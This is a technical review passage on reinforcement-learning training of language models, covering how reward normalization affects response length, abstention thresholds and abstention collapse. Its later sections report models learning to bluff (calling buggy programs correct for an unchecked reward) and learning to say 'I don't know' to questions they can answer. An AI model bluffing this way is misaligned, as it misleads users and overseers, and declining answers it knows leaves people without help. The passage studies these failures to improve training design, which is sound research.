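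R / (T(1 − λ)), where R = r − V(last state)

With λ = 0.95 and R = −1, this average is −0.20 for a 100-token response and −0.02 for a 1,000-token one. A longer wrong answer therefore has a lower loss, but when R is positive, a shorter response has the lower loss. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that negative rewards make responses longer and positive rewards make them shorter.

If this is right, scoring wrong answers 0 could affect length differently from scoring them −1. But the theorem assumes that R has the same sign as r, and whether it does depends on what the value function has learned. The table shows R for a wrong and a correct answer on a prompt that the policy solves 20% of the time.

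| Rewards | R if V predicts 0 | R if V is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 / +1 | −0.2 / +0.8 |
| −1 and +1 | −1 / +1 | −0.4 / +1.6 |

Early in training, the value function may still predict about zero, in which case wrong answers are penalized under −1/+1 scoring but not under 0/1 scoring. Once its predictions are accurate, the advantages under the two scorings differ only by a factor of 2.

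The value function must also be nearly constant, which is a strong assumption. The error term is smaller than the main term only if V changes by less than |R|/T per token, or 0.001 in a 1,000-token response with |R| = 1. A good value function should drop by far more than that when the response contains a decisive mistake.

A lower loss for longer responses also does not by itself show that the gradient lengthens them. The factor of 1/T comes from averaging the loss over the response's tokens, as in GRPO. The separate effect of λ is to put most of the penalty on the last 20 or so tokens, including the one that ends the response.

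Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four problems it never solved, with a constant reward of −0.5. Loss fell as responses got longer. The formula predicts that pattern regardless of why responses get longer, so repeating the run with a constant reward of 0 or +0.5 would be a more informative test.

They warn against λ = 1 because the error then grows with response length. But Ahmadian and colleagues got the highest reward at that setting in the RLHF experiments described in the first section.

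They later extend the argument to GRPO with two theorems. If a response has a negative advantage, making its end-of-sequence token less likely reduces the loss. If two correct responses have the same advantage, the first token of the shorter one usually gets a larger gradient. The second result depends on the ratio of the two lengths, so it comes from dividing by response length, a step whose importance they had questioned.

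### A second phase on solvable problems

*Concise Reasoning* proposes training first on hard problems and then briefly on problems the model sometimes solves, where positive rewards should shorten responses. Fatemi and colleagues ran this second phase with PPO on only eight MATH problems. A correct boxed answer earned 1, a wrong boxed answer −0.5, and a response without a boxed answer −1.

| Test | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
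|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.2 → 81.0 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9 → 90.3 | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5 → 30.0 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3 → 51.7 | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6 → 69.4 | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4 → 88.1 | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6 → 53.1 | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7 → 58.1 | 1,093 → 701 |

Average length fell by 54% for the smaller model and 40% for the larger one. Average accuracy rose slightly, but only because of MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Every mathematics score fell, by 1.2 to 3.2 points.

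The shortening could be explained without the PPO argument. Before this phase, the 7-billion-parameter model's correct answers on MATH500 averaged 3,204 tokens and its wrong ones 10,436. Part of that gap exists because harder problems need longer answers. But if wrong answers also tend to be longer than correct answers to the same problem, any method that makes correct answers more likely will shorten responses. In a separate experiment on AIME problems that the model sometimes solved, responses got shorter under both PPO and GRPO as accuracy rose.

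### Learning not to stop

Setlur, Yang and colleagues argue in *e3* (2025) that penalties for wrong answers can usefully lengthen responses. When a wrong answer ends with the end-of-sequence token, the penalty makes stopping at that point less likely. The lost probability moves to other tokens, which may include a word such as "Wait" that begins another check.

Whether extra attempts help depends on how well the model can check its own work. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of being correct, and the model always recognizes a correct answer, five attempts raise its chance of success to 67%. If it cannot distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, extra attempts add little.

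Setlur and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with a version that ignored all negative advantages. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model made more attempts and wrote longer responses under ordinary GRPO. Without negative advantages, both measures levelled off and performance was worse. The pattern was similar on harder mathematics problems. Both versions averaged the loss over tokens, so division by response length can't explain the difference.

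They also trained the model on multiplication, which it could not check well. Response length rose and fell without a clear trend, and a larger token budget soon stopped helping. After they fine-tuned the same model to verify its steps, reinforcement learning produced longer responses and better results.

The average gradient alone doesn't explain why negative advantages mattered so much. By the identity above for correct and wrong responses, wrong answers contribute only a fraction p of the expected update on a prompt with success rate p, and they push it in the same direction as correct answers. If a prompt is solved 10% of the time, ignoring the wrong answers should shrink the expected update by 10% without changing its direction.

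The difference probably comes from the path training takes. Reinforcing only correct answers acts like a low baseline, which makes a policy repeat whatever has already worked. When Setlur and colleagues ignored negative advantages, the next-token probabilities became much more concentrated. They also prove, for a simplified policy, that a training step against a wrong action with high probability tends to spread probability over the alternatives.

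In a simulation of that policy, average length rose from 15 to 45 steps while the policy learned not to stop early, then fell once it found the correct action. The later fall was not observed in language models.

### Training on only correct or only wrong answers

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, separated correct and wrong answers more fully. They computed GRPO's advantages as usual, then updated the model on all answers, only the wrong ones, or only the correct ones. They report no response lengths for this experiment, but they tested each model with limits of 32K and 8K tokens. A larger drop in score from 32K to 8K suggests longer responses. The table gives this drop in percentage points.

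| Model and test | Both | Only wrong | Only correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| 1.5B, AMC 2023 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 7B, AMC 2023 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B without length division, AIME 2024 | – | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| 1.5B without length division, AMC 2023 | – | 4.2 | 2.6 |

The models trained only on wrong answers lost the most accuracy in every comparison. Most of the gap remained after Mu and colleagues removed the length division, which suggests that training on wrong answers also lengthens responses in some other way, as *e3* proposes. However, the gaps are small, and accuracy under a length limit measures response length only indirectly.

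Mu and colleagues were surprised that training only on wrong answers worked nearly as well as standard training. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 35.0 after training on wrong answers, 34.0 on correct ones and 36.4 on both, up from 28.8. This is less surprising given that the expected update for each prompt has the same direction in all three cases. The weight between prompts changes, since wrong answers contribute most on prompts where the model usually succeeds and correct answers on prompts where it usually fails.

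*Magistral* found no effect of normalization on response length, but it varied the division by standard deviation, not the division by length. Its result therefore doesn't contradict the evidence for length bias.

### Additive and multiplicative length penalties

Rewards can also favour length directly. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained chat models against a learned reward model, using an objective that does not divide by response length. On the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, the 8-billion-parameter model's responses grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A 4-billion-parameter model's score on the same benchmark rose from 66.6 to 85.8, but its score on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, fell from 40.1 to 33.9. Much of the extra text apparently raised scores without improving the responses.

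The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for length from the reward. This can cause problems when every response in a group is wrong, because their rewards then differ only by length. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, wrong answers of 400, 500 and 600 tokens receive rewards of −0.04, −0.05 and −0.06. After division by the standard deviation, their advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22, so training strongly reinforces the shortest wrong answer. In Li and colleagues' experiments, an additive penalty quickly shortened responses and lowered the task reward at every strength they tried.

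Their method, GR³, multiplies the reward instead:

adjusted reward = R / (1 + α · length / average length in the group)

With 0/1 rewards, the length penalty affects only correct answers. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so a group of wrong answers doesn't push the policy toward shorter responses. With graded rewards, the penalty is larger for better answers.

The formula assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and a reward offset changes what it encourages. Suppose α is 0.33, the value used for mathematics, and the average length is 550 tokens.

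| Rewards for wrong and correct | Adjusted reward, 100-token wrong answer | Adjusted reward, 1,000-token wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 and +1 | −0.94 | −0.63 |
| 1 and 2 | +0.94 | +0.63 |

Under −1/+1 rewards, the same formula favours long wrong answers, and under rewards of 1 and 2 it favours short ones. Group centering can't undo this because it happens after the multiplication. For chat, Li and colleagues kept rewards in the right range by taking the difference between each response's score and a reference response's score, then passing it through a function with outputs between 0 and 1.

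In GR³, too, only length affects the advantages when every answer in a group is correct, so Li and colleagues discard those groups. They set α in a short trial so that a top-scoring response of average length almost always keeps a non-negative advantage. Longer correct answers can still get a negative one.

The results suggest that much of the length of GRPO's responses is unnecessary, at least on easier problems. For a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO raised the average response length on MATH500 from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. GR³ reached 94.0% with 1,764 tokens. On the harder AIME 2024, GR³ scored 60.1 with 7,923 tokens, while GRPO scored 57.1 with 11,079. In chat, the 8-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard score rose from 77.2 to 92.8 with almost no change in length.

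### Side effects of length penalties

Li and colleagues also compared several ways of controlling response length in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. One was a penalty from Arora and Zanette (2025) that applies only to correct answers and is based on how many standard deviations a response's length is above its group's average.

| Training | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
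| GRPO | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Limit of 4K tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Limit of 8K tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Standard-deviation penalty, weight 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Standard-deviation penalty, weight 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| GR³ | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

A fixed limit hurt accuracy on hard problems, which need long answers, but barely affected it on easy ones. The standard-deviation penalty did the reverse. On easy problems, a model's answers become nearly equal in length, so a difference of a few tokens can be penalized as much as a difference of thousands on a hard problem. GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies small differences in graded rewards in the same way.

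Mu and colleagues saw a milder version with a different design. They rewarded brevity only among correct answers, mostly on problems the model already solved at least 75% of the time, and measured length differences in units of 500 tokens. With a 4K limit on training responses, average length fell by 20%. Accuracy dropped by 3.7 points on MATH-500 but only 0.4 on AIME 2024. This length reward didn't use the standard deviation, so rewarding brevity mainly on easy problems may be enough to hurt performance on them.

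Li and colleagues give an example of how the stronger compression affected reasoning. Asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees counter-clockwise, a model trained with the standard-deviation penalty wrote one line of faulty trigonometry and answered −2i. Multiplying by i gives the correct answer, −2 + 7i.

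## Abstention and refusal: when normalization rewrites the payoff

A model that loses reward for wrong answers can avoid the loss by declining to answer, which developers often want to some extent. If a wrong answer earns 0, a guess can't lose reward, so training favours guessing over "I don't know". To correct this, developers commonly give 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. They choose λ to set how sure the model should be before it answers, but normalization can change that threshold.

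Abstention here means admitting ignorance. It differs from a safety refusal, in which the model declines a request because of what it asks for.

### The abstention threshold

If the model's answer to a question is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better when p is above λ/(1 + λ). This is Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper on when a classifier should decline to classify. The threshold is 50% for λ = 1, 82% for λ = 4.5 and 90% for λ = 9.

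With any three payoffs R, A and W for a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer, the threshold is

(A − W) / (R − W)

A policy that maximizes expected reward answers when its probability of being correct exceeds (a − w)/(c − w), where c, w and a are the payoffs for a correct answer, a wrong answer and abstaining. Adding the same offset to all three payoffs leaves this threshold unchanged, because the offset cancels in both differences. Multiplying all three by the same positive constant also leaves it unchanged, because the constant cancels in the ratio. Changing only the abstention payoff changes the numerator, which shifts the threshold.

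| Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 75% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | −4.5 | 82% |

The mistake in the fifth row is easy to make. A developer might add 1 to the answer checker's scores, changing 1 and −1 to 2 and 0, while a separate piece of code still gives abstentions 0. Abstaining then never scores higher than guessing.

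Subtracting the group mean is safe. If a is the probability that the model answers at all, the expected push on answering is proportional to

a(1 − a) [(1 + λ)p − λ]

It changes sign at Chow's threshold whatever a is.

### How division erases the penalty

For 0/1 rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes only how much each question counts, which gives the arcsine objective. With three possible rewards, the division can also change which response the model should prefer on a single question.

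Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, work out the case where the model rarely answers. A group of G responses then usually contains at most one answer, with reward r, and G − 1 abstentions with reward 0. The mean is r/G and the standard deviation is |r|√(G − 1)/G, so the answer's advantage is

(r − r/G) / (|r|√(G − 1)/G) = sign(r) √(G − 1)

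The size of r has cancelled. In a group of eight with λ = 4.5, the advantages of the lone answer are:

| Lone answer | Reward | Advantage without division | Advantage with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +0.88 | +2.65 |
| Wrong | −4.5 | −3.94 | −2.65 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes a wrong answer count as much as a right one. The average advantage of answering becomes (2p − 1)√(G − 1), which is positive whenever p is above 50%. Training therefore encourages answers at 51% confidence even though the developer asked for 82%. If λ is below 1, the division raises the threshold instead. A penalty of 0.25 should allow answers above 20% confidence, but the policy is only encouraged to answer above 50%.

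The effect depends on how often the model answers. In a very large group that contains many answers, the standard deviation is close to its true value, and dividing by it doesn't change whether training encourages or discourages answering. For a question between the two thresholds, training with division therefore encourages answers when they are rare and discourages them when they are common. Che and colleagues show that the answer rate settles at an intermediate level that depends on the group size.

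Small groups make this worse. The next table sums over every possible group of eight for λ = 4.5, assuming each question has its own parameter and there is no KL penalty.

| Chance that an answer is right | Answers without division | Answers with division |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Never | Never |
| 60% | Never | 21% of the time |
| 70% | Never | 72% of the time |
| 75% | Never | Always |
| 90% | Always | Always |

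With groups of two, the threshold is exactly 50% at any answer rate, because two different rewards always become advantages of +1 and −1.

Che and colleagues checked the erasure by the same kind of enumeration. They also used groups of 64 and 256 to train a four-parameter layer that took a fixed signal from a language model and decided whether to answer. Once answers were rare, the expected update was the same for penalties of 1, 4 and 9. They did not test the erasure by training a full language model. Dropping the division or using one divisor for the whole batch avoids the problem.

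### How a model can learn to answer nothing

Even with the penalty intact, training can produce a model that abstains on everything. Che and colleagues trace this to a factor that the reward and the KL penalty share. Let v be the log-odds of answering and v₀ its value under the reference policy. The gradient of the KL-penalized objective with respect to v is

a(1 − a) [ (1 + λ)p − λ − β(v − v₀) ]

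The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. As answers become rare, the reward gradient and the pull back towards the reference shrink together. An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for staying varied, shrinks in the same way.

A shared factor doesn't by itself change where the two forces balance. If every question has its own parameter and β is small, Che and colleagues prove that the model ends up making the right decision on each one. Collapse requires three conditions:

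- **Answering everything loses reward.** The average accuracy on the training questions is below the threshold.
- **Questions share a bounded readout.** The decision to answer depends on a confidence signal with a limited range, plus a bias that applies to every question.
- **Abstention is an action during training.** A model that abstains gets no information about whether its answer would have been right.

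Suppose λ = 4.5 and the model is right 25% of the time on hard questions, which make up four fifths of the total, and 95% of the time on easy ones. Answering earns an average of −3.13 on a hard question and +0.73 on an easy one, or −2.36 overall. Lowering the shared bias is the fastest way to reduce the loss, but it also makes the model abstain on easy questions. The model then answers too rarely to get much feedback that would help it tell the two kinds apart.

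As the model stops answering, average reward rises from −2.36 towards 0, so the reward curve looks like steady improvement. In Che and colleagues' theory, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. The model can eventually learn to answer the easy questions again, but this can take an extremely long time.

Discarding groups that contain only abstentions saves optimizer steps but does not fix this, because the discarded groups still have to be sampled. If the model answers 0.1% of the time, 99.2% of groups of eight are all abstentions, so the code has to sample about 125 groups on average to find a usable one.

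The direction of the KL penalty matters more. The gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), does not vanish as answers become rare. Che and colleagues say RLHF does not use this direction, but GRPO's usual estimate in the loss has exactly this gradient for a single choice (see the first section). The protection is still weak. In the example above, with β = 0.04 and a reference that answers 88% of the time, the reward and penalty balance when the model answers about 1.5% of the time. A finite batch may also contain none of the rare answers that produce most of the penalty's gradient.

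### The collapse experiments

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 models with short trivia questions and a threshold of 82%. The model was right 15% to 35% of the time on 80% of the training questions, and at least 90% of the time on the rest. Its first token had to be a symbol for either answering or abstaining, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly.

The researchers then measured that probability on 500 new easy questions. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three seeds, and after 8,000 steps it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

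A control run set the reward advantages of the hard questions to zero and kept everything else the same, including the KL penalty on those questions and the random numbers. The median stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three seeds. This is strong evidence that the pressure to abstain came from the hard questions and spread to the easy ones through shared parameters.

At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient on a fixed test batch was zero, compared with 108 in the control, and the KL gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. These measurements confirm that both gradients had vanished, but they don't show that a different penalty would have prevented the collapse. Repeating the run with the reversed divergence would test that.

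A single run used a 7-billion-parameter model that was more cautious at the start. When allowed to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it was able to answer. The median probability of answering still fell by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It recovered somewhere between steps 6,310 and 7,943 and ended at 1.0, but the recovery was incomplete because the average was only 0.65. In the matching control, the median rose to 0.93 within ten steps.

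All of these full-model runs used a leave-one-out baseline without dividing by the standard deviation. The collapse can therefore happen without that division, and it is a separate problem from the erasure of the penalty.

The conditions were narrow in other ways. Both models came from one family, and Che and colleagues built the question mix so that answering everything would lose reward. They allowed abstention only at the first token, so they did not test free-form abstentions, where the model can begin to reason before it decides whether to answer. The analysis also leaves out clipping and length normalization.

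### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model always answers and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Developers apply the threshold afterwards, showing the answer only if c is high enough. The training score is

αY + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the weight on being right. The last part is the Brier score, which is highest on average when c equals the true probability p. The expected gradient with respect to c is 2(p − c). It has no factor of a(1 − a), so it doesn't vanish when the model is unsure.

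The weight α has to be above 1. With α = 0 and an accurate report, the expected score is 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.79 when p is 30% and 0.91 when p is 10%. The model could therefore raise its score by answering hard questions less accurately and reporting low confidence in those answers. With α = 2, the two scores become 1.39 and 1.11, so answering more accurately raises the score.

In the 1.5-billion-parameter runs with the same question mix, coverage rose from 47% to 78–81% across three seeds. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average squared error of the confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22. One 7-billion-parameter run ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a squared error of 0.05.

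In the experiment, a small trained layer estimates confidence from the model's internal state, so the results do not show that a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words. The smaller model's coverage also remained well below what its accuracy would justify, which Che and colleagues attribute to that layer.

### TruthRL, TIAR and the reward for abstaining

TruthRL, a 2025 training method, uses GRPO with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. It reduced wrong answers without making the model abstain on everything. Che and colleagues give three reasons why this doesn't contradict their results. TruthRL's penalty λ is already 1, so replacing it with 1 changes nothing. Its training data may also contain enough answerable questions that answering everything would not lose reward. Where answering everything does lose reward, average reward would also rise during a collapse.

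The last reason is the weakest, because other measurements show that such models keep answering. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with TruthRL's rewards as its comparison baseline. After 20 steps, this model averaged 67% accuracy across the datasets in AbstentionBench, which tests whether models abstain when they should. The settings differ too much from Che and colleagues' runs to compare step counts, but the model had clearly not stopped answering.

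Pan and colleagues object that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives every question the same 50% threshold. They replace the 0 with 1 − 2p̂, where p̂ is the fraction of the group's answers that were correct. Abstaining then earns up to 1 on a hard question and as little as −1 on an easy one.

This doubles the gap in average reward between answering and abstaining, which strengthens the push in either direction, but it doesn't move the threshold. Answering earns 2p̂ − 1 on average, so abstaining is still better only when p̂ is below 50%. A fixed threshold doesn't assume that questions are equally difficult, contrary to what Pan and colleagues suggest, because the model can compare each question's p with the same threshold.

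Changing the reward for abstaining changes the group's mean and standard deviation, which changes the advantage of every other response. TIAR therefore computes advantages with an abstention reward of 0, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantages of the abstentions. The table shows a group with one right answer, three wrong answers and four abstentions, where p̂ is 25%.

| Method | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
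|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 for abstaining | +1.89 | −1.13 | +0.38 |
| Reward of 1 − 2p̂ for abstaining | +1.26 | −1.26 | +0.63 |
| TIAR | +1.89 | −1.13 | +0.88 |

Adding the new reward before normalization cuts the advantage of the rare right answer by a third. TIAR avoids this, but it can't restart learning on a question the model has stopped answering, because a group of eight abstentions has no p̂ and still contributes nothing.

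In Pan and colleagues' ablation, the version that changed the reward before normalization scored 0.76 points lower than the TruthRL baseline on accuracy and 0.15 higher on abstention F1. Abstention F1 combines how often the model abstains when it should with how often its abstentions are justified. TIAR beat the baseline's F1 on 17 of 31 datasets. Each result comes from one run, and another ablation suggests that runs vary a lot. On one dataset, accuracy was 54% with no adjustment, 37% at an adjustment strength of 0.3 and 56% at 0.5. The benchmark scores are therefore weaker evidence that the solution works than the table's arithmetic is that the problem exists.

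*Abstain-R1*, another 2026 method, rewards the model jointly for abstaining and for clarifying afterwards, according to Che and colleagues. Abstentions in the same group can therefore earn different rewards, depending on their content.

### When bluffing pays better than trying

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a broader version of the same choice. One response earns a fixed payoff b that nobody checks. The other earns r if a checker accepts it and 0 otherwise, and the model succeeds with probability p. Trying pays better than the unchecked response when

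p r / b > 1

Offsetting their abstention reward by λ changes the payoffs from 1, 0 and −λ to 1 + λ, λ and 0, which fits this form with r = 1 + λ and b = λ. The condition then becomes Chow's rule.

In their programming task, the model says whether a Python function is correct. It gets a reward of b whenever it says "correct". If it says "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and it gets r only if the input works. The model can therefore bluff by calling a buggy program correct, and it always gets b for doing so. With abstention, the safe choice is instead to say "I don't know", and the model fails by saying it too often.

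A third task is to determine whether a statement follows from given facts and rules written in Datalog, a simple logic language. The model earns b for answering, without a proof, that the statement follows. It earns r on a statement that does not follow only if it lists every statement that does.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained models at different payoff ratios in seven conditions. They subtracted the group mean from each reward but did not divide by the standard deviation. A run survived if the model still attempted at least 60% of the relevant items, and collapsed if it attempted at most 20%. For each condition, the table gives the two closest ratios where every run survived at one and every run collapsed at the other. Here p is the success rate before this training.

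| Task and model | p | All collapsed at pr/b | All survived at pr/b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-step proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Same, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-step proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Same, after extra training | 0.77 | – | 1.07 |
| Python, Qwen coder 3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Python, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Abstention, grade-school mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

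No run above 1 collapsed, and the prediction uses no fitted constants. The actual boundary is less exact than the formula's, since some runs slightly below 1 survived and both Python brackets are wide. Most entries come from one or two seeds.

### The random-pay control

Runs can survive below 1 because training raises the success rate p. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a control that gave a reward of r at random, with probability equal to the model's initial success rate, whether or not the attempt was valid. Both had the same expected payoff at the start, but only the checker's rose as the model improved.

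Of the nine matched pairs below the threshold, five runs with the checker survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. All nine runs with random rewards collapsed. At a ratio of 0.95 on the two-step Datalog task, honesty first fell in all four runs with the checker, then recovered to between 68% and 85% after 160 steps. Their success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio to about 1.06.

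In these runs, bluffs earn more reward than attempts at first, so attempts become less frequent, but the remaining attempts improve. The model recovers if its success rate crosses the threshold before attempts become too rare. Bottman and Oblomkov built a simple simulation of these two effects and recorded its predictions for the three-step task before running the task. At a ratio of 0.92, the simulation gave each of the three checked runs a 4% to 13% chance of recovering, and none did.

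The order of training can matter as much as the final payoffs. After an initial phase that rewarded only valid proofs and lists, the three-step model stayed at least 67% honest through 160 steps at a payoff ratio of r/b = 1.39. A model trained at that ratio from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest in the first 40 steps.

The abstention runs, which used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, show the same competition. The model initially answered 70.1% of the problems correctly. Under Chow's rule, the break-even penalty at that accuracy is λ = 2.34.

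| Penalty λ | Accuracy needed | Abstentions after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two seeds) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.36 | 90% | At least 99% (two seeds) |

At λ = 2.93, answering initially lost reward on average, but accuracy on the attempted problems rose above 75% within 40 steps and the model kept answering. At λ = 9.36, accuracy reached only 77% to 80% before the model stopped answering. It then abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

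These runs extend Che and colleagues' finding to a setting where the model can work through a problem before it writes "I don't know". They also show that a harsh penalty need not ruin training if learning raises average accuracy above the threshold in time. Bottman and Oblomkov did not run the random-pay control for abstention, so the evidence for the race is weaker here than on Datalog.

### The pull from other items and the harm from overpaying

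In the programming task, "correct" is a bluff on buggy programs and the right answer on working ones. Updates from working programs therefore make the model more likely to bluff on buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov add this pull to the condition for a single step:

p̃ r / b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ is the strength of the pull. The estimate of κ comes from how closely the gradients for the two kinds of program align. For both Python models, the corrected threshold at the start of training corresponds to a pr/b of about 2.1.

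The pull fades as the model settles on the right answer for working programs. A run with a ratio between 1 and 2.1 should therefore get worse before it gets better. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen coder's detection of buggy programs fell from 66% to 0% by step 30, then climbed to 39% by step 100. When the researchers trained it on buggy programs alone, detection rose to 92% in ten steps, but by step 30 the model was calling every program buggy, including the working ones.

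Rewarding the honest verdict too much has a similar effect. The push to say "buggy" spreads to working programs, and above a ratio of about 2.2 it outweighs the push to say "correct" that comes from training on those programs. The table gives the share of held-out working programs that each model called correct.

| Model | Before training | Ratio of 2, step 100 | Ratio of 3, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
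| Qwen coder 3B | 80% | 79% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5 | 74% | 78% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, the two models detected 93% and 87% of buggy programs. A developer who measured only the detection rate would think the higher payoff had worked. Each result comes from a single seed, but both models behaved as Bottman and Oblomkov predicted from gradients at the start of training.

### How division moves the payoff threshold

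Standard GRPO would shift these thresholds again, because dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges small gaps between rewards. In a group with four bluffs that earn 0.60 and four valid attempts that earn 0.65, this division raises the attempts' advantage from 0.025 to 1.

This favours attempts on items where the model nearly always succeeds. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated the effect from measured success rates on 995 Datalog items, using groups of eight. The push changed sign near pr/b = 1 without division and at r = b, or pr/b = 0.77, with it. So dividing would make honest attempts easier to sustain here, although in the earlier calculation with λ = 4.5 it led the model to answer when it should have abstained. They did not train with the division, so this shift is a prediction.

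The threshold under division depends on both the average success rate and how success rates vary across items, so two datasets with the same average accuracy can require different payoffs.

### When a judge sets the payoff

Bottman and Oblomkov note that when a group has only two reward values, the normalized advantages depend only on how many responses received each value. This limits what a developer can achieve by adjusting the credit for abstaining. The table shows the advantage of an abstention when an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected answer earns 0.

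| Group of eight | Credit of 0.5 | Credit of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 accepted answers, 4 abstentions | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 rejected answers, 4 abstentions | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 3 accepted, 2 rejected, 3 abstentions | −0.16 | +0.45 |

The size of the credit for abstaining matters only when a group contains both accepted and rejected answers. If the model proposes the same answer to a question whenever it doesn't abstain, normalization cancels the size of the credit, and whether training favours answering or abstaining depends only on whether the judge accepts that answer.

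Yue and Vance (2026) show in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* how far such verdicts can spread. They trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models to answer factual questions or abstain, using GRPO with group-level division and a credit of 0.5. In many runs, a language model judged the answers, with a strict cut-off so that it would reject enough of them to teach abstention.

In one set of 750 training questions, the Llama model correctly answered twelve about the capitals of former states, but a strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama abstained on 98% of the other former-state capital questions it could answer correctly before, even though none of them had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had declined to answer.

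To isolate the cause, Yue and Vance copied another set of the judge's verdicts and changed only those on the twelve answers. This version accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did. Llama abstained on 5% of unseen former-state capitals when all twelve answers were accepted, and on 90% when all were rejected. The overall abstention rate stayed between 6% and 8%, so a developer watching only that rate would have missed the change.

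As in Che and colleagues' runs, the models stopped giving answers they still knew, and training on a few questions affected many others. But here the abstentions were concentrated in a recognizable kind of question. Questions about present-day capitals were almost unaffected, so shared parameters don't necessarily make a model abstain on every question.

Four of the six runs in which Yue and Vance trained Qwen with the answer key for NQ-open, a set of search-engine questions, ended with the model answering "I don't know" to everything. The key wrongly rejected well over a third of correct answers, and the untrained model was right on only 26% of new questions when forced to answer. Answering everything therefore earned much less than the 0.5 available for abstaining, which meets Che and colleagues' first condition. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.2 did not prevent the collapse.

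These four models also lost ability, unlike those Che and colleagues tested. When forced to answer, they were right on only 4% of questions. Low average reward doesn't guarantee collapse. With the strictest judge setting, which accepted 35% of the untrained model's answers, the models still abstained selectively.

Yue and Vance found a simple alternative to a judge. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model and used the majority answer as the key if at least 20 agreed. Otherwise, they rewarded only abstention. Averaged over six combinations of model and dataset, the result was within 0.2 points of training with the answer key, on a 100-point scale. None of the method's 18 runs collapsed, though it needed a stricter cut-off for a model that was often confidently wrong.

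### Safety refusal is a separate question

These results all concern abstention and do not establish the same failures for safety refusal. Division hides the size of the reward gap in both cases, as the earlier example with safety weights showed, but the other findings may not apply to refusal. A safety reward depends on the user's request, and refusing a harmless request usually earns less than answering it. Answering may therefore remain the better choice across the whole training set, and the main condition for abstention collapse would then not hold.

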